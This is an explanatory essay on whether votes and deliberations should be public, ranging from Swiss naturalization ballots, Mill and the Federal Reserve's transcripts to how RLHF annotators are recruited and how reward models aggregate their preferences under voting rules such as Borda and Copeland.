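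In 2008 the whole country voted on a Swiss People's Party initiative that would have let every municipality choose its own naturalization procedure, including secret ballots, and would have abolished the right to appeal. Voters rejected it by 1,415,249 to 804,730, or 64% to 36%, according to Année Politique Suisse, a yearbook of Swiss politics. Only the canton of Schwyz, where ballots on citizenship were a tradition, voted in favour, with 60%. That fits Madison's expectation that an aim with a local majority will often fail in a larger electorate. But 47% of people polled that year said that the people must be able to decide on naturalizations, so the result doesn't show that the Swiss had turned against popular votes altogether. Some of that 47% presumably also wanted applicants to be able to appeal, and others may have disliked the initiative because it took power from the cantons.

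Emmen's own voters had already chosen, by two to one after the court's ruling, to let a commission decide on applications. According to Année Politique Suisse, even the local branch of the Swiss People's Party, whose initiative had introduced the secret ballot, supported the change.

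## Mill's case for open voting and what publicity does in practice

John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that people vote more honestly when others can see how they vote. Evidence from Switzerland gives this claim little support, because the move to councils helped immigrants almost as much where people had voted by a show of hands as where they had used secret ballots.

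### A vote as a trust

Supporters of the secret ballot, such as the politician John Bright, called the vote a right. Mill replies that a vote is power over other people, and nobody can have a moral right to that. He calls it a trust, which the holder must use for others' benefit, as a trustee manages money for a child. If the vote belonged to the voter for his own sake, nobody could blame him for selling it. Because he holds it in trust, he can wrong the public by using it badly, and the public is entitled to see how he votes.

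Mill accepts secret votes in private clubs, where a vote on a new member shows only whether the others want his company. Swiss politicians who wanted towns to vote on citizenship applications without giving reasons treated the town as such a club, though a rejected applicant usually goes on living under the town's laws.

Mill's argument also assumes that many voters have one set of preferences for private reasons and another for public reasons, and would like to admit only to the second. Open voting gives them a reason to act on the preferences they can admit. They can still defy public opinion, but a voter who expects criticism has to work out beforehand how he will answer it, and will probably go ahead only if he is confident in his reasons.

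Mill's example is the American states that had refused to pay their debts, where he hopes an unprincipled voter would feel "the shame of looking an honest man in the face". Rhode Island's paper money suggests that shame restrains only people who suspect they are doing wrong. The legislature acted openly, and many of its supporters believed they were relieving distress.

In 1861 most men and all women in Britain could not vote in parliamentary elections. Mill suggests that a man's wife and daughters are entitled to know whether he supports a candidate who would let married women own property. One could reply that the women should have votes themselves, and a secret ballot to protect them. Mill had once found this kind of reply conclusive, but he came to think that some people are fit to influence voters before they are fit to vote.

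Mill would keep open voting even if everyone had a vote, and this part of his case is more durable. Each member of a community can have an interest opposed to the community's, even though the community as a whole can't. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, all the farmers have votes, and each still gains by making the others pay for his road.

### Landlords, employers and bribes

Mill concedes that open voting can make a voter answerable to a powerful individual instead of the public. He thinks secrecy was justified in the late Roman republic and would have been a great gain in England thirty years before he wrote, when landlords and employers controlled many votes. By 1861, he believed, coercion was declining and selfish voting was the greater danger. He took the spread of bribery as one sign that voters now pleased themselves and not their landlords.

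Parliament rejected open voting in the Ballot Act of 1872, which had voters mark a printed paper in private and put it in a box. Until then, British voters had declared their choice in public. After the election of 1868, landlords in west Wales evicted tenants who had voted Liberal, which strengthened the case for secrecy.

A threat works because the voter is punished for his vote whichever side wins. Suppose a tenant would gain £100 from a Liberal victory and has one chance in a thousand of casting the deciding vote. A Liberal vote is then worth 10p to him on average. If it also carries a one-in-ten risk of an eviction that would cost him £20, his expected loss is £2, which is 20 times as much. Shame works in the same way, so even mild disapproval could have the effect Mill wanted. Open voting adds to the power of whoever is watching, whether an honest neighbour or the landlord.

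A secret ballot also makes bribes less reliable. If a candidate pays voters £2 each and only one in four votes as agreed, each vote costs him £8. He can still pay his opponent's supporters to stay at home, because anyone can see who turns up. Bribery remained common in the British election of 1880, and Parliament limited campaign spending three years later.

Defenders of secrecy need evidence that powerful people could observe votes, and that voters chose differently once their votes were secret. The economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found such a change in Chile, which introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958. Before the reform, right-wing parties, traditionally associated with the big landowners, did much better in places where many farm workers depended on a landlord. Afterwards the difference disappeared. This shows that the workers were freer, but they may have voted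 for their own interests rather than the public good.

Mill's case for open voting needs evidence that coercion is rare and that onlookers push voters towards the public good. Evidence for the second claim is harder to find, because the onlookers often belong to the majority whose partial interest is the problem. The Swiss assemblies are evidence against that claim.

### Bentham, Kant and Elster

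The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, a friend of Mill's father, expected people in power to pursue private or class interests that conflicted with the general interest unless the public was watching. He called these "sinister interests". In *Political Tactics*, written around 1791, he argued that a legislature should publish its debates and its members' votes, with exceptions such as information that would help an enemy. But to protect voters, he wanted them to elect those members by secret ballot.

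These positions are consistent. Voters can remove a legislator, so they need to know what he did. Mill could answer that a voter also exercises power over others, but nobody can vote a voter out. People who dislike his choice can only criticise him or punish him informally, as the Welsh landlords did.

Under Immanuel Kant's test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it, which he calls its maxim, would have to stay secret for the action to succeed. Kant reasons that if announcing a plan would make everyone resist it, the plan must threaten everyone with injustice. For example, a ruler who means to break a treaty as soon as it becomes inconvenient can't say so, because nobody would sign it. The test applies to the general principle and not to every detail, so police can keep tomorrow's raid secret if they can say openly that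 they carry out raids without warning.

Kant adds that a plan can pass the test and still be unjust, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his intentions. This seriously limits the test when it is applied to majorities, because the lower-floor households can announce that they mean to profit from closing the lift and will still win the vote.

The political theorist Jon Elster explains in *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998) and other essays how public debate can restrain people who remain selfish. He argues that a speaker can't persuade an audience by saying that a proposal suits him, so he has to appeal to the common interest. If his argument fits his own interest too neatly, listeners will recognize the self-interest behind it. And once he has used the argument, he can't easily drop it when it no longer favors him.

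At a residents' meeting, a ground-floor household might argue for closing the lift on the principle that nobody should pay for what they don't use. A top-floor neighbour then asks to stop paying for the garden, which only the ground floor uses. The household must either give up the subsidy for its garden or publicly abandon its principle. Elster calls this pressure "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". The restraint is partial, because a clever speaker can often find a principle that requires little sacrifice from him. Public commitments also make it harder for people to back down after hearing a better argument.

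### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The interest-rate committee of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, provides a rare test of how publicity affects debate. Its 19 members meet eight times a year. All of them speak, but only 12 have a vote at any one time. Under Alan Greenspan, chairman from 1987 to 2006, members first gave prepared statements of their views on the economy. Greenspan then proposed an interest rate, the others responded, and the committee voted.

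Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members thought the staff later destroyed the tapes, and most didn't know until October 1993 that typed transcripts remained in the archives. Congress was then pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. It later extended this to new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said when they expected publication.

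Greenspan had warned Congress that members would stop testing half-formed ideas and the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, investigated whether he was right, using meetings from 1989 to 1997. In their model, members want to make the right decision but also want to look competent, so publicity can make them hold back. In a later summary, they note that Madison had the same worry about the convention that wrote the US Constitution and thought its secrecy had been critical to its success.

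After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposed rate, even when Meade and Stasavage adjusted for economic conditions and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. An earlier version of the study, Meade and Stasavage (2004), reports a similar result for the committee's announced leaning on future rates. Official votes didn't change. This is what one would expect if publicity caused the drop in voiced disagreement, because the Federal Reserve already published votes before 1993. But members dissented in official votes so rarely that a small change would have been hard to detect.

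Official votes also understated disagreement. In her corrected figures for *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005), 11.8% of voting members' statements on the interest rate disagreed with Greenspan, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Members without a vote disagreed 19.3% of the time. Meade suggests that voters may have kept small disagreements out of the official record to avoid weakening the institution. She cites a larger gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40% in private conference votes and 9% in official decisions.

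### Better preparation and more conformity

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, studied the same change by using computers to analyze what members said. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used a program to sort vocabulary into 40 topics. To measure agreement, they identified which topics were associated with the spoken disagreements Meade had coded by hand, then used the topics each member raised to estimate the probability that the member agreed with Greenspan.

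They doubted that a simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 could isolate the effect of publicity, because the economy changed, new members with more academic backgrounds joined, and staff began to edit the transcripts lightly. So they also compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Publication should affect newer members more because they have more of a reputation to build.

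The table shows both comparisons for the 19 members who were serving in October 1993. All changes are percentages of the average before publication. The last column shows how much more a member's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve.

| What members did | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for newer members |
|---|---|---|
| Economic discussion: numbers cited | +53% | +48% |
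| Policy discussion: numbers cited | +45% | +78% |
| Policy discussion: separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Policy discussion: questions asked | −29% | −52% |
| Policy discussion: estimated probability of agreeing with Greenspan | −1.3%* | +3.5% |

*Not statistically significant.

In the economic discussion, newer members brought more data and raised more topics than before, relative to experienced colleagues, as one would expect if they prepared more thoroughly. In the policy discussion, where they had to react to Greenspan's proposal, they asked fewer questions, kept to fewer topics and were more likely to agree with him. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publicity increased both preparation and conformity.

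The evidence for preparation is indirect, because nobody recorded how long members studied before a meeting. The researchers also ran a placebo test, pretending that the change had happened in October 1990, and found almost no significant effects. But newer members' additional use of numbers in the economic discussion was about as large as in the real comparison, though too variable to be significant, which makes that result less secure.

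The evidence that dissent fell is also mixed. Meade and Stasavage find a decline across the committee, while Hansen and colleagues find no significant average change and only a modest difference between newer and more experienced members. When they used the hand-coded disagreements directly, the difference was in the same direction but wasn't significant. Publication probably discouraged some open disagreement, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

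Hansen and colleagues measured influence to judge whether the gain in preparation outweighed the loss of candour. They counted a member as influential if other influential members later took up the same topics, a method similar to ranking web pages by links. Newer members became more influential after 1993, both within meetings and from one meeting to the next, and the researchers infer that these members' remarks had become more informative.

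Part of the increase between meetings might reflect conformity instead. If a newer member copies Greenspan's topics and Greenspan returns to them at the next meeting, the newer member will look influential. The increase within meetings is harder to explain this way, since newer members' topics in the economic discussion had become less like their colleagues'. Even real influence over topics doesn't show that the committee set better interest rates, which neither study measures.

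Publicity is only one influence on dissent. Lacker (2024), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, counts 0.73 dissents per meeting under Ben Bernanke, 0.70 under Janet Yellen and 0.31 under Jerome Powell up to spring 2024. All three chaired the committee after the change. Meade reports that dissents at the Bank of England averaged 17% of official votes in the years after mid-1998. Committee members can evidently disagree on the record if the committee's norms permit dissent.

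### Publishing rules, reasons or votes

These cases involve publishing different things. Publishing a rule doesn't expose any individual to pressure, and it lets people check whether officials have followed it. A town that wanted to reject Yugoslavs would have to put that in its criteria, where a court could strike it down. Some AI companies publish rules for their chatbots, which similarly lets outsiders check whether the chatbots follow them. But as Kant saw, a strong enough majority can publish an unjust rule and still enforce it.

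Published reasons let outsiders challenge the grounds for a particular decision. Swiss courts could overturn a rejection, so the duty to give reasons could help applicants even where public opinion was against them. The Federal Reserve studies, sometimes taken as a warning against this kind of openness, tested the narrower effect of publishing transcripts with every remark and the speaker's name. Before 1993, the public already received short accounts of the committee's discussions, without names.

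Committee members feel pressure when their names are published alongside what they said, and a five-year delay doesn't seem to remove it, probably because careers last longer than that. A committee can reduce the pressure by publishing the arguments on each side without saying who made them. Members may then prepare somewhat less carefully, since outsiders can't tell who did the work.

Publishing each person's vote exposes people to pressure most directly, because a landlord or party boss needs to know only which way someone voted, and it reveals little about why they voted that way. For representatives the exposure is usually worth it, since citizens can't hold them to account without knowing how they voted. The case is much weaker for ordinary voters. Mill's best argument is that people think harder when they must account for their choices, but that supports asking voters to explain their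 votes more than it supports publishing them.

The residents could therefore debate the lift openly and then vote in secret. The top floors could challenge bad arguments, and nobody would risk a quarrel by voting with them. But the ground-floor household could also concede the point about the garden in the meeting and then vote to keep its subsidy, because a secret ballot that protects people from their landlords also lets them vote against what they said in public.

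## The InstructGPT labelers and whose preferences are collected

In an election, the law determines who may vote. A company that trains an AI system on human ratings chooses the raters, writes the question they answer, and can stop using anyone whose answers it doesn't trust. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a useful early example because its researchers published how they did this.

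In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues made InstructGPT by using RLHF to further train GPT-3, a language model that often failed to do what users asked. Annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

### How OpenAI chose and instructed its labelers

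The researchers hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a test in which they flagged sensitive passages, ranked several answers to the same request, and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the replies. Because the researchers couldn't legally hire by demographic group, they also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech about. The final choice was partly subjective, but the researchers generally looked for at least 75% agreement with their own labels.

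A test like this can determine the majority view among labelers before they vote. Suppose 100 people apply, of whom 60 like detailed answers and 40 like brief ones, and the researchers like brief ones. If half the test questions depend on length and everyone agrees about the rest, the 60 match the researchers only 50% of the time and fail. The researchers hire the other 40, who all vote for brevity even though most applicants wanted detail. OpenAI's cutoff was flexible and its test covered much more than taste, so any real effect was probably weaker.

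For each request, labelers ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons for training the reward model. The researchers gave labelers written instructions on what to value and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. While collecting the training data, they told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed that order for the final evaluations.

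The evaluation instructions also mixed judgment with preference. Labelers had to assess whether an answer was accurate, which is a judgment. In borderline cases, they had to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is closer to a preference.

Labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To save money, most comparisons had only one labeler, whose choice stood without a majority. A majority could have an influence only later, when the reward model pooled choices from thousands of different requests.

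An agreement rate of about 73% could reflect mistakes or a consistent disagreement among labelers. If all 40 labelers shared the same standard but each picked the wrong answer 16% of the time, any two of them would agree about 73% of the time. If 34 labelers always agreed and the other six always took the opposite view, the average pair would agree about 74% of the time. Pooling more ratings would correct the mistakes in the first case, but in the second it would only make the six easier to outvote.

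Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they wrote the instructions and settled the difficult cases. They also name OpenAI's customers as an influence, because most of the requests came from customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's own networks. The researchers don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

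Nineteen labelers answered a demographic survey. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans only 17%. The labelers were also able to work in English.

The researchers also hired a separate group of labelers who took no screening test and produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened labelers did, and they agreed with one another slightly more, at 77.3%. This is some evidence that the screening didn't select people with unusual preferences. But the new group came from the same two suppliers, so we can't infer from it what pensioners or people who don't read English would have preferred. Most people would also probably prefer a model that follows instructions to one that doesn't, whatever their views on divisive questions.

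### Three roles for an annotator

Whether screening annotators for agreement is a fault depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about a fact or a community's opinion that the designers don't know. Or, as a sample of the public, they may have the authority to decide because of whom they represent.

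| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | Does agreement show quality? | Does a majority label make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Yes, especially agreement with the designers | Usually, since disagreement is mostly error |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Yes, if their errors are independent | Usually, for Condorcet's reasons |
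| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | No, because the community may be divided | No, the percentage is what matters |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to give this answer? | No, because members may legitimately disagree | Perhaps, but only with an argument that it is fair |

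Coyne thinks annotators should have different roles for different questions. A company may reasonably choose its chatbot's tone, so annotators can extend the company's judgment there. Whether a chatbot has given the correct dose of a medicine is a matter of fact, and annotators who know about medicine can provide evidence. Whether a swear word in a song lyric is offensive depends on what a community thinks. If 60% of its members object and 40% don't, a majority label of "offensive" loses the division that the designers were trying to measure. Coyne would give annotators authority over whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy.

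By this account, screening for agreement with the researchers made sense for InstructGPT because its labelers mostly extended the researchers' judgment. It would have made no sense if OpenAI had claimed that the labelers spoke for the public. Coyne calls mixing the two roles flatly inconsistent and warns that a company could do it to shift responsibility, by presenting decisions it controlled as those of independent people.

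He also finds a milder confusion in the instructions. Labelers who must decide whether an answer is "harmless" may apply company policy, their own moral views or their community's standards. If labelers choose different standards, the reward model learns a mixture of them. Elections have the same problem when some voters report their interests and others judge the public good.

Authority seems the hardest role for annotators to fill. Coyne argues that they need to be representative and that the company must consent to be bound by their decisions. He compares this to a government setting up an independent agency. But Rhode Island's judges lost their posts within a year of frustrating the legislature that appointed them, and a company can end a contractor's work more easily than a legislature can remove a judge. If annotators keep their authority only while the company likes their decisions,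 they are closer to advisers.

Coyne mainly recommends replacing the single overall rating with separate questions, each with its own annotators and rules. He admits that somebody must still decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to, say, politeness. Dividing the work makes that decision easier to see but doesn't settle who should make it.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, gave their annotators more freedom, mostly letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the researchers recruited workers mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Workers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations,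 they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two.

Anthropic's researchers selected workers for how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations were, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. They didn't select for agreement with themselves, and workers and researchers later agreed only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Coyne classes this as an attempt to gather evidence, because the researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking.

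However, only about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data. If they contributed equally, 13 of them made more than half of all the choices. Each worker also rated replies within his own conversation, so the group never voted on the same pair. Condorcet's theorem therefore gives little reason for confidence in their choices.

Ordinary majority voting has the weakness that it ignores how strongly people prefer an option. Bai and colleagues asked workers how strongly they preferred a reply, which would have helped, but they used the answers only to discard the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally.

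### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) takes a different approach to detecting toxic comments online. It keeps annotators' disagreements and lets someone decide afterwards whose views should count. The dataset contained 107,620 comments with five ratings each, given by 17,280 people on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). When the ratings were reduced to toxic or not toxic, they conflicted 36% of the time. The usual method trains software to predict the majority's label, so the software learns the view of the largest group.

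Jury learning instead predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment, using the comment's text, the person's earlier ratings and details such as gender, race and politics. A moderator then chooses the makeup of an imaginary jury, such as six conservatives and six liberals. The software draws many juries with that makeup, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

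Suppose three-quarters of women and a quarter of men find a comment toxic. A jury of four women and eight men would probably vote seven to five that it is acceptable, but with eight women and four men, the jury would probably find it toxic by the same margin. Eighteen moderators of online communities designed their own juries, with 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-white jurors and 31.5 times its share of non-binary jurors. Using these juries changed 14% of the software's decisions.

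Coyne treats jury learning as a case of authority, because it emphasises who is speaking. That seems a little generous, since Gordon and colleagues say that the person building the system is responsible for choosing the jury, and whoever chooses the jurors has a good deal of control over the verdict. The jurors' ratings are also predictions, which miss the person's real rating by an average of 0.62 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that ignores who is rating. Still, an ordinary dataset also has a jury, and its makeup depends on who happened to sign up. With jury learning, a website could publish the makeup it chose, and its users could object.

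### Larger and more varied pools

Later projects recruited more widely than InstructGPT, which used 40 contractors. The PRISM dataset (Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, 2024) collected feedback on AI systems from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that people's preferences about AI answers are subjective and depend on context. But PRISM averages only 20 people per country, so it is better suited to showing that people differ than to measuring what any one country wants.

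Meta's Community Alignment project (2025) compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' answers varied much less than the people's preferences, according to *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI conference, 2026). Recruiting different annotators can't solve this problem. If every answer on offer is cautious and secular, an annotator who wants religious advice can't say so by choosing between two of them, just as a voter can't support a policy that no candidate proposes. The project therefore proposed ways to generate more varied answers for people to compare.

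Asking people for a single best answer can also hide which other answers they would accept. Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge answers to 107 questions. Three people judged the three answers to each question, and they could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the questions, at least two of the three people accepted more than one answer. The paper's opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Some people would say 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

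Chua and colleagues connect the result to Malaysia's mix of cultures, but the 79% figure is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had more than one answer with majority support. The study does show that picking one winner discards answers most people found acceptable. A larger study would be needed to show how often culture is the reason.

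### How much it matters who annotates

Ali and colleagues tested whether different annotators produce different models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to questions related to gender, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The answers came from a model without safety training, so some were quite offensive. People who rated the same answer gave different scores about 85% of the time.

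Some of the disagreement was between groups of participants. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

The researchers then trained separate versions of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings outscored those trained on Black participants' ratings by a similar margin. One likely reason is that stricter ratings change a model more, since the groups whose ratings produced the higher-scoring models had been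 stricter raters.

The scores don't show that one group's model is better for everyone. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned them. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it applied a single standard of toxicity and a single standard of emotional awareness. Conservatives and liberals disagreed about what emotional awareness looks like, so a conservative might well prefer the model that scored lower. Even within a group, agreement about toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

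The way the researchers recorded and combined ratings made a larger difference than the annotators' group.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Five-point scale, ratings averaged | −0.229 |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, every rating kept | −0.198 |
| Five-point scale, majority vote | −0.158 |
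| Five-point scale, first person's rating only | −0.146 |
| Five-point scale, only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Part of the gap may arise because keeping every rating also gives the model more examples to learn from, while training only on full agreement discards most of the data. The comparison between averaging and majority voting is more convincing, since both reduce several ratings of an answer to one. If three people rate an answer 2, 2 and 5, the majority's rating is 2 and the average is 3, so only the average reflects the person who found it extremely toxic. In this experiment, a majority vote did barely better than using whichever rating came first.

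These figures cover only toxicity on one sensitive subject, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily serve everyone. But they suggest that a company could recruit a balanced pool of labelers and then lose much of the benefit by reducing each disagreement to a majority label.

### How a pool acquires a partial interest

The result could favour some users over others without anyone in these projects acting in bad faith, partly because of how workers were paid. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage careful work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but workers on Mechanical Turk produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it. Anyone paid per task earns less for their time by spending longer on each one. The researchers didn't expect workers to check facts thoroughly, and workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. A link makes an answer look well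 supported, and an annotator who doesn't click it saves a few seconds but can end up favouring a reply that gives the user no usable source.

Country and language can have a similar effect. Bai and colleagues tried an international pool of workers, judged the quality considerably lower from spot-checks, and used Americans instead, though they say they didn't study this systematically. Their decision may have been right, but people who look for sophisticated English writing will tend to hire people with a certain education, whose tastes then shape the model for everyone. At least 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, so a Bangladeshi labeler had little chance to say what a good answer in Bengali would be.

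Instructions may be the strongest influence on labelers' choices, because every labeler receives them. OpenAI's researchers told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly to blame, because labelers rewarded hedging and the reward model learned to do the same. A more representative group of labelers following the same instruction would probably have produced much the same answer.

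## One hundred annotators, three answers and one reward model

A company that recruited a perfectly representative group of annotators would still need a rule for combining their choices when they disagree. Training a reward model applies such a rule, even if the developers never consciously picked one.

In an invented example, 100 annotators compare three answers to a question about how to repot a fern. Answer A is one line long, B is a paragraph and C is a full page. The 55 annotators in the brevity group rank A first, B second and C third. The 45 in the detail group rank B first, C second and A third.

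| Comparison | Prefer the shorter answer | Prefer the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| A (line) against B (paragraph) | 55 | 45 |
| A (line) against C (page) | 55 | 45 |
| B (paragraph) against C (page) | 100 | 0 |

Answer A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both other answers in head-to-head majority votes. But 45 annotators rank it last, while all of them rank B first or second.

Jean-Charles de Borda, a French contemporary of Condorcet, proposed a voting rule that gives weight to this kind of broad support. An answer's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. B has 45% support against A and 100% against C, so its score is 0.725. A scores 0.55 and C scores 0.225.

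### Why a reward model puts the paragraph first

A reward model gives each answer y a score r(y). The Bradley–Terry model converts the scores of two answers, y and z, into a predicted probability that an annotator prefers y:

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. During training, software adjusts the scores to make the total loss as small as possible. Each comparison adds this much to the loss:

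loss = ln(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the annotator's choice scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove that this procedure ranks answers by their Borda scores if annotators compare every pair equally often. They assume unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

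If a share p of annotators prefers y to z, the derivative of the average loss on that pair with respect to r(y) is σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p, the predicted share minus the actual share. When the loss is at its minimum, these differences add up to zero across all of y's opponents, since otherwise changing r(y) would reduce the loss further. So the model's average predicted support for y equals y's average actual support, which is its Borda score.

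Counting each answer as tying with itself doesn't affect the order. With these ties included, average predicted support is the same increasing function of the reward score for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward score.

In the fern example, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.53 above A, and C about 0.99 below A. The model therefore predicts that 37% of annotators prefer A to B and 73% prefer A to C, when the actual figure is 55% in both cases. The two errors cancel, because the average of 37% and 73% is 55%. No three scores could fit all the comparisons, because A's equal support against B and C would require B and C to have equal scores, yet everyone prefers B to C.

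Because of this small lead, the next stage of training can make the chatbot choose B almost every time. In the simplest mathematical model, the trained chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(k·r), where r is the answer's score from the reward model and k measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. If the chatbot originally gave each answer a third of the time, k = 1 makes it choose B 55% of the time and A 33%. With k = 10, it chooses B more than 99% of the time, although most annotators prefer A.

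The result is a compromise that nobody strongly opposes, which may be what a company wants from a chatbot that millions of people use. Halpern and colleagues also report the standard criticism of Borda's rule, that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the brevity group claimed to prefer C to B, A would come first. The paper proposes a reward model that learns a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Developers could see from a wide range for A that people disagree about it, but they would still have to decide what to do.

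### Why majority labels put the one-line answer first

Developers sometimes collect several choices for each pair and keep only the majority choice. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent projects do this and treat the minority's choices as noise. In the fern example, the training data would then show only that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, with no record of the 45 people who disagreed about A.

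Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, show that a reward model trained on majority labels follows Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. A Condorcet winner always comes first because it is an option that wins every contest.

Majority relabelling also creates a technical problem, because it makes all the labels for each pair agree. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) note in *Differential Voting* that the loss then has no finite minimum, since widening the gap between the scores always reduces it further. Developers must therefore penalise large scores or stop training early, and their choice affects how strongly the chatbot favours A. An and colleagues design a loss function that imitates Copeland's rule and keeps the scores finite.

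Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF often finds the Condorcet winner without relabelling. Developers usually collect only one label per pair, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, so no pair has conflicting labels. If one answer wins all its comparisons in such data, the reward model ranks it first. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is why RLHF works well despite breaking many of the standards that theorists set for voting rules.

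The answer that wins among the collected labels may not be the one most people prefer. Suppose a different randomly chosen annotator labels each of the three fern comparisons. A wins both of its comparisons only 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55). B always beats C, so it wins both of its comparisons whenever it beats A, which is 45% of the time. In the remaining 25%, the labels form a cycle. A reward model also learns from thousands of similar requests, so its predictions probably move back towards the true 55–45 split, and its ranking towards the Borda ranking.

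So the winning answer can depend on whether an engineer keeps every label or only the majority's. Either way, the company can truthfully say it trained the chatbot on human preferences.

### The same choices can hide opposite interests

Whether A or B serves the annotators better depends on how much each answer is worth to them. The table gives two possible sets of values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

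| | A (line) | B (paragraph) | C (page) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If a paragraph suits almost everyone** | | | |
| Brevity group (55 people) | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Detail group (45 people) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average welfare | 0.55 | 0.945 | 0.405 |
| **If mainly the brevity group cares** | | | |
| Brevity group (55 people) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Detail group (45 people) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average welfare | 0.595 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

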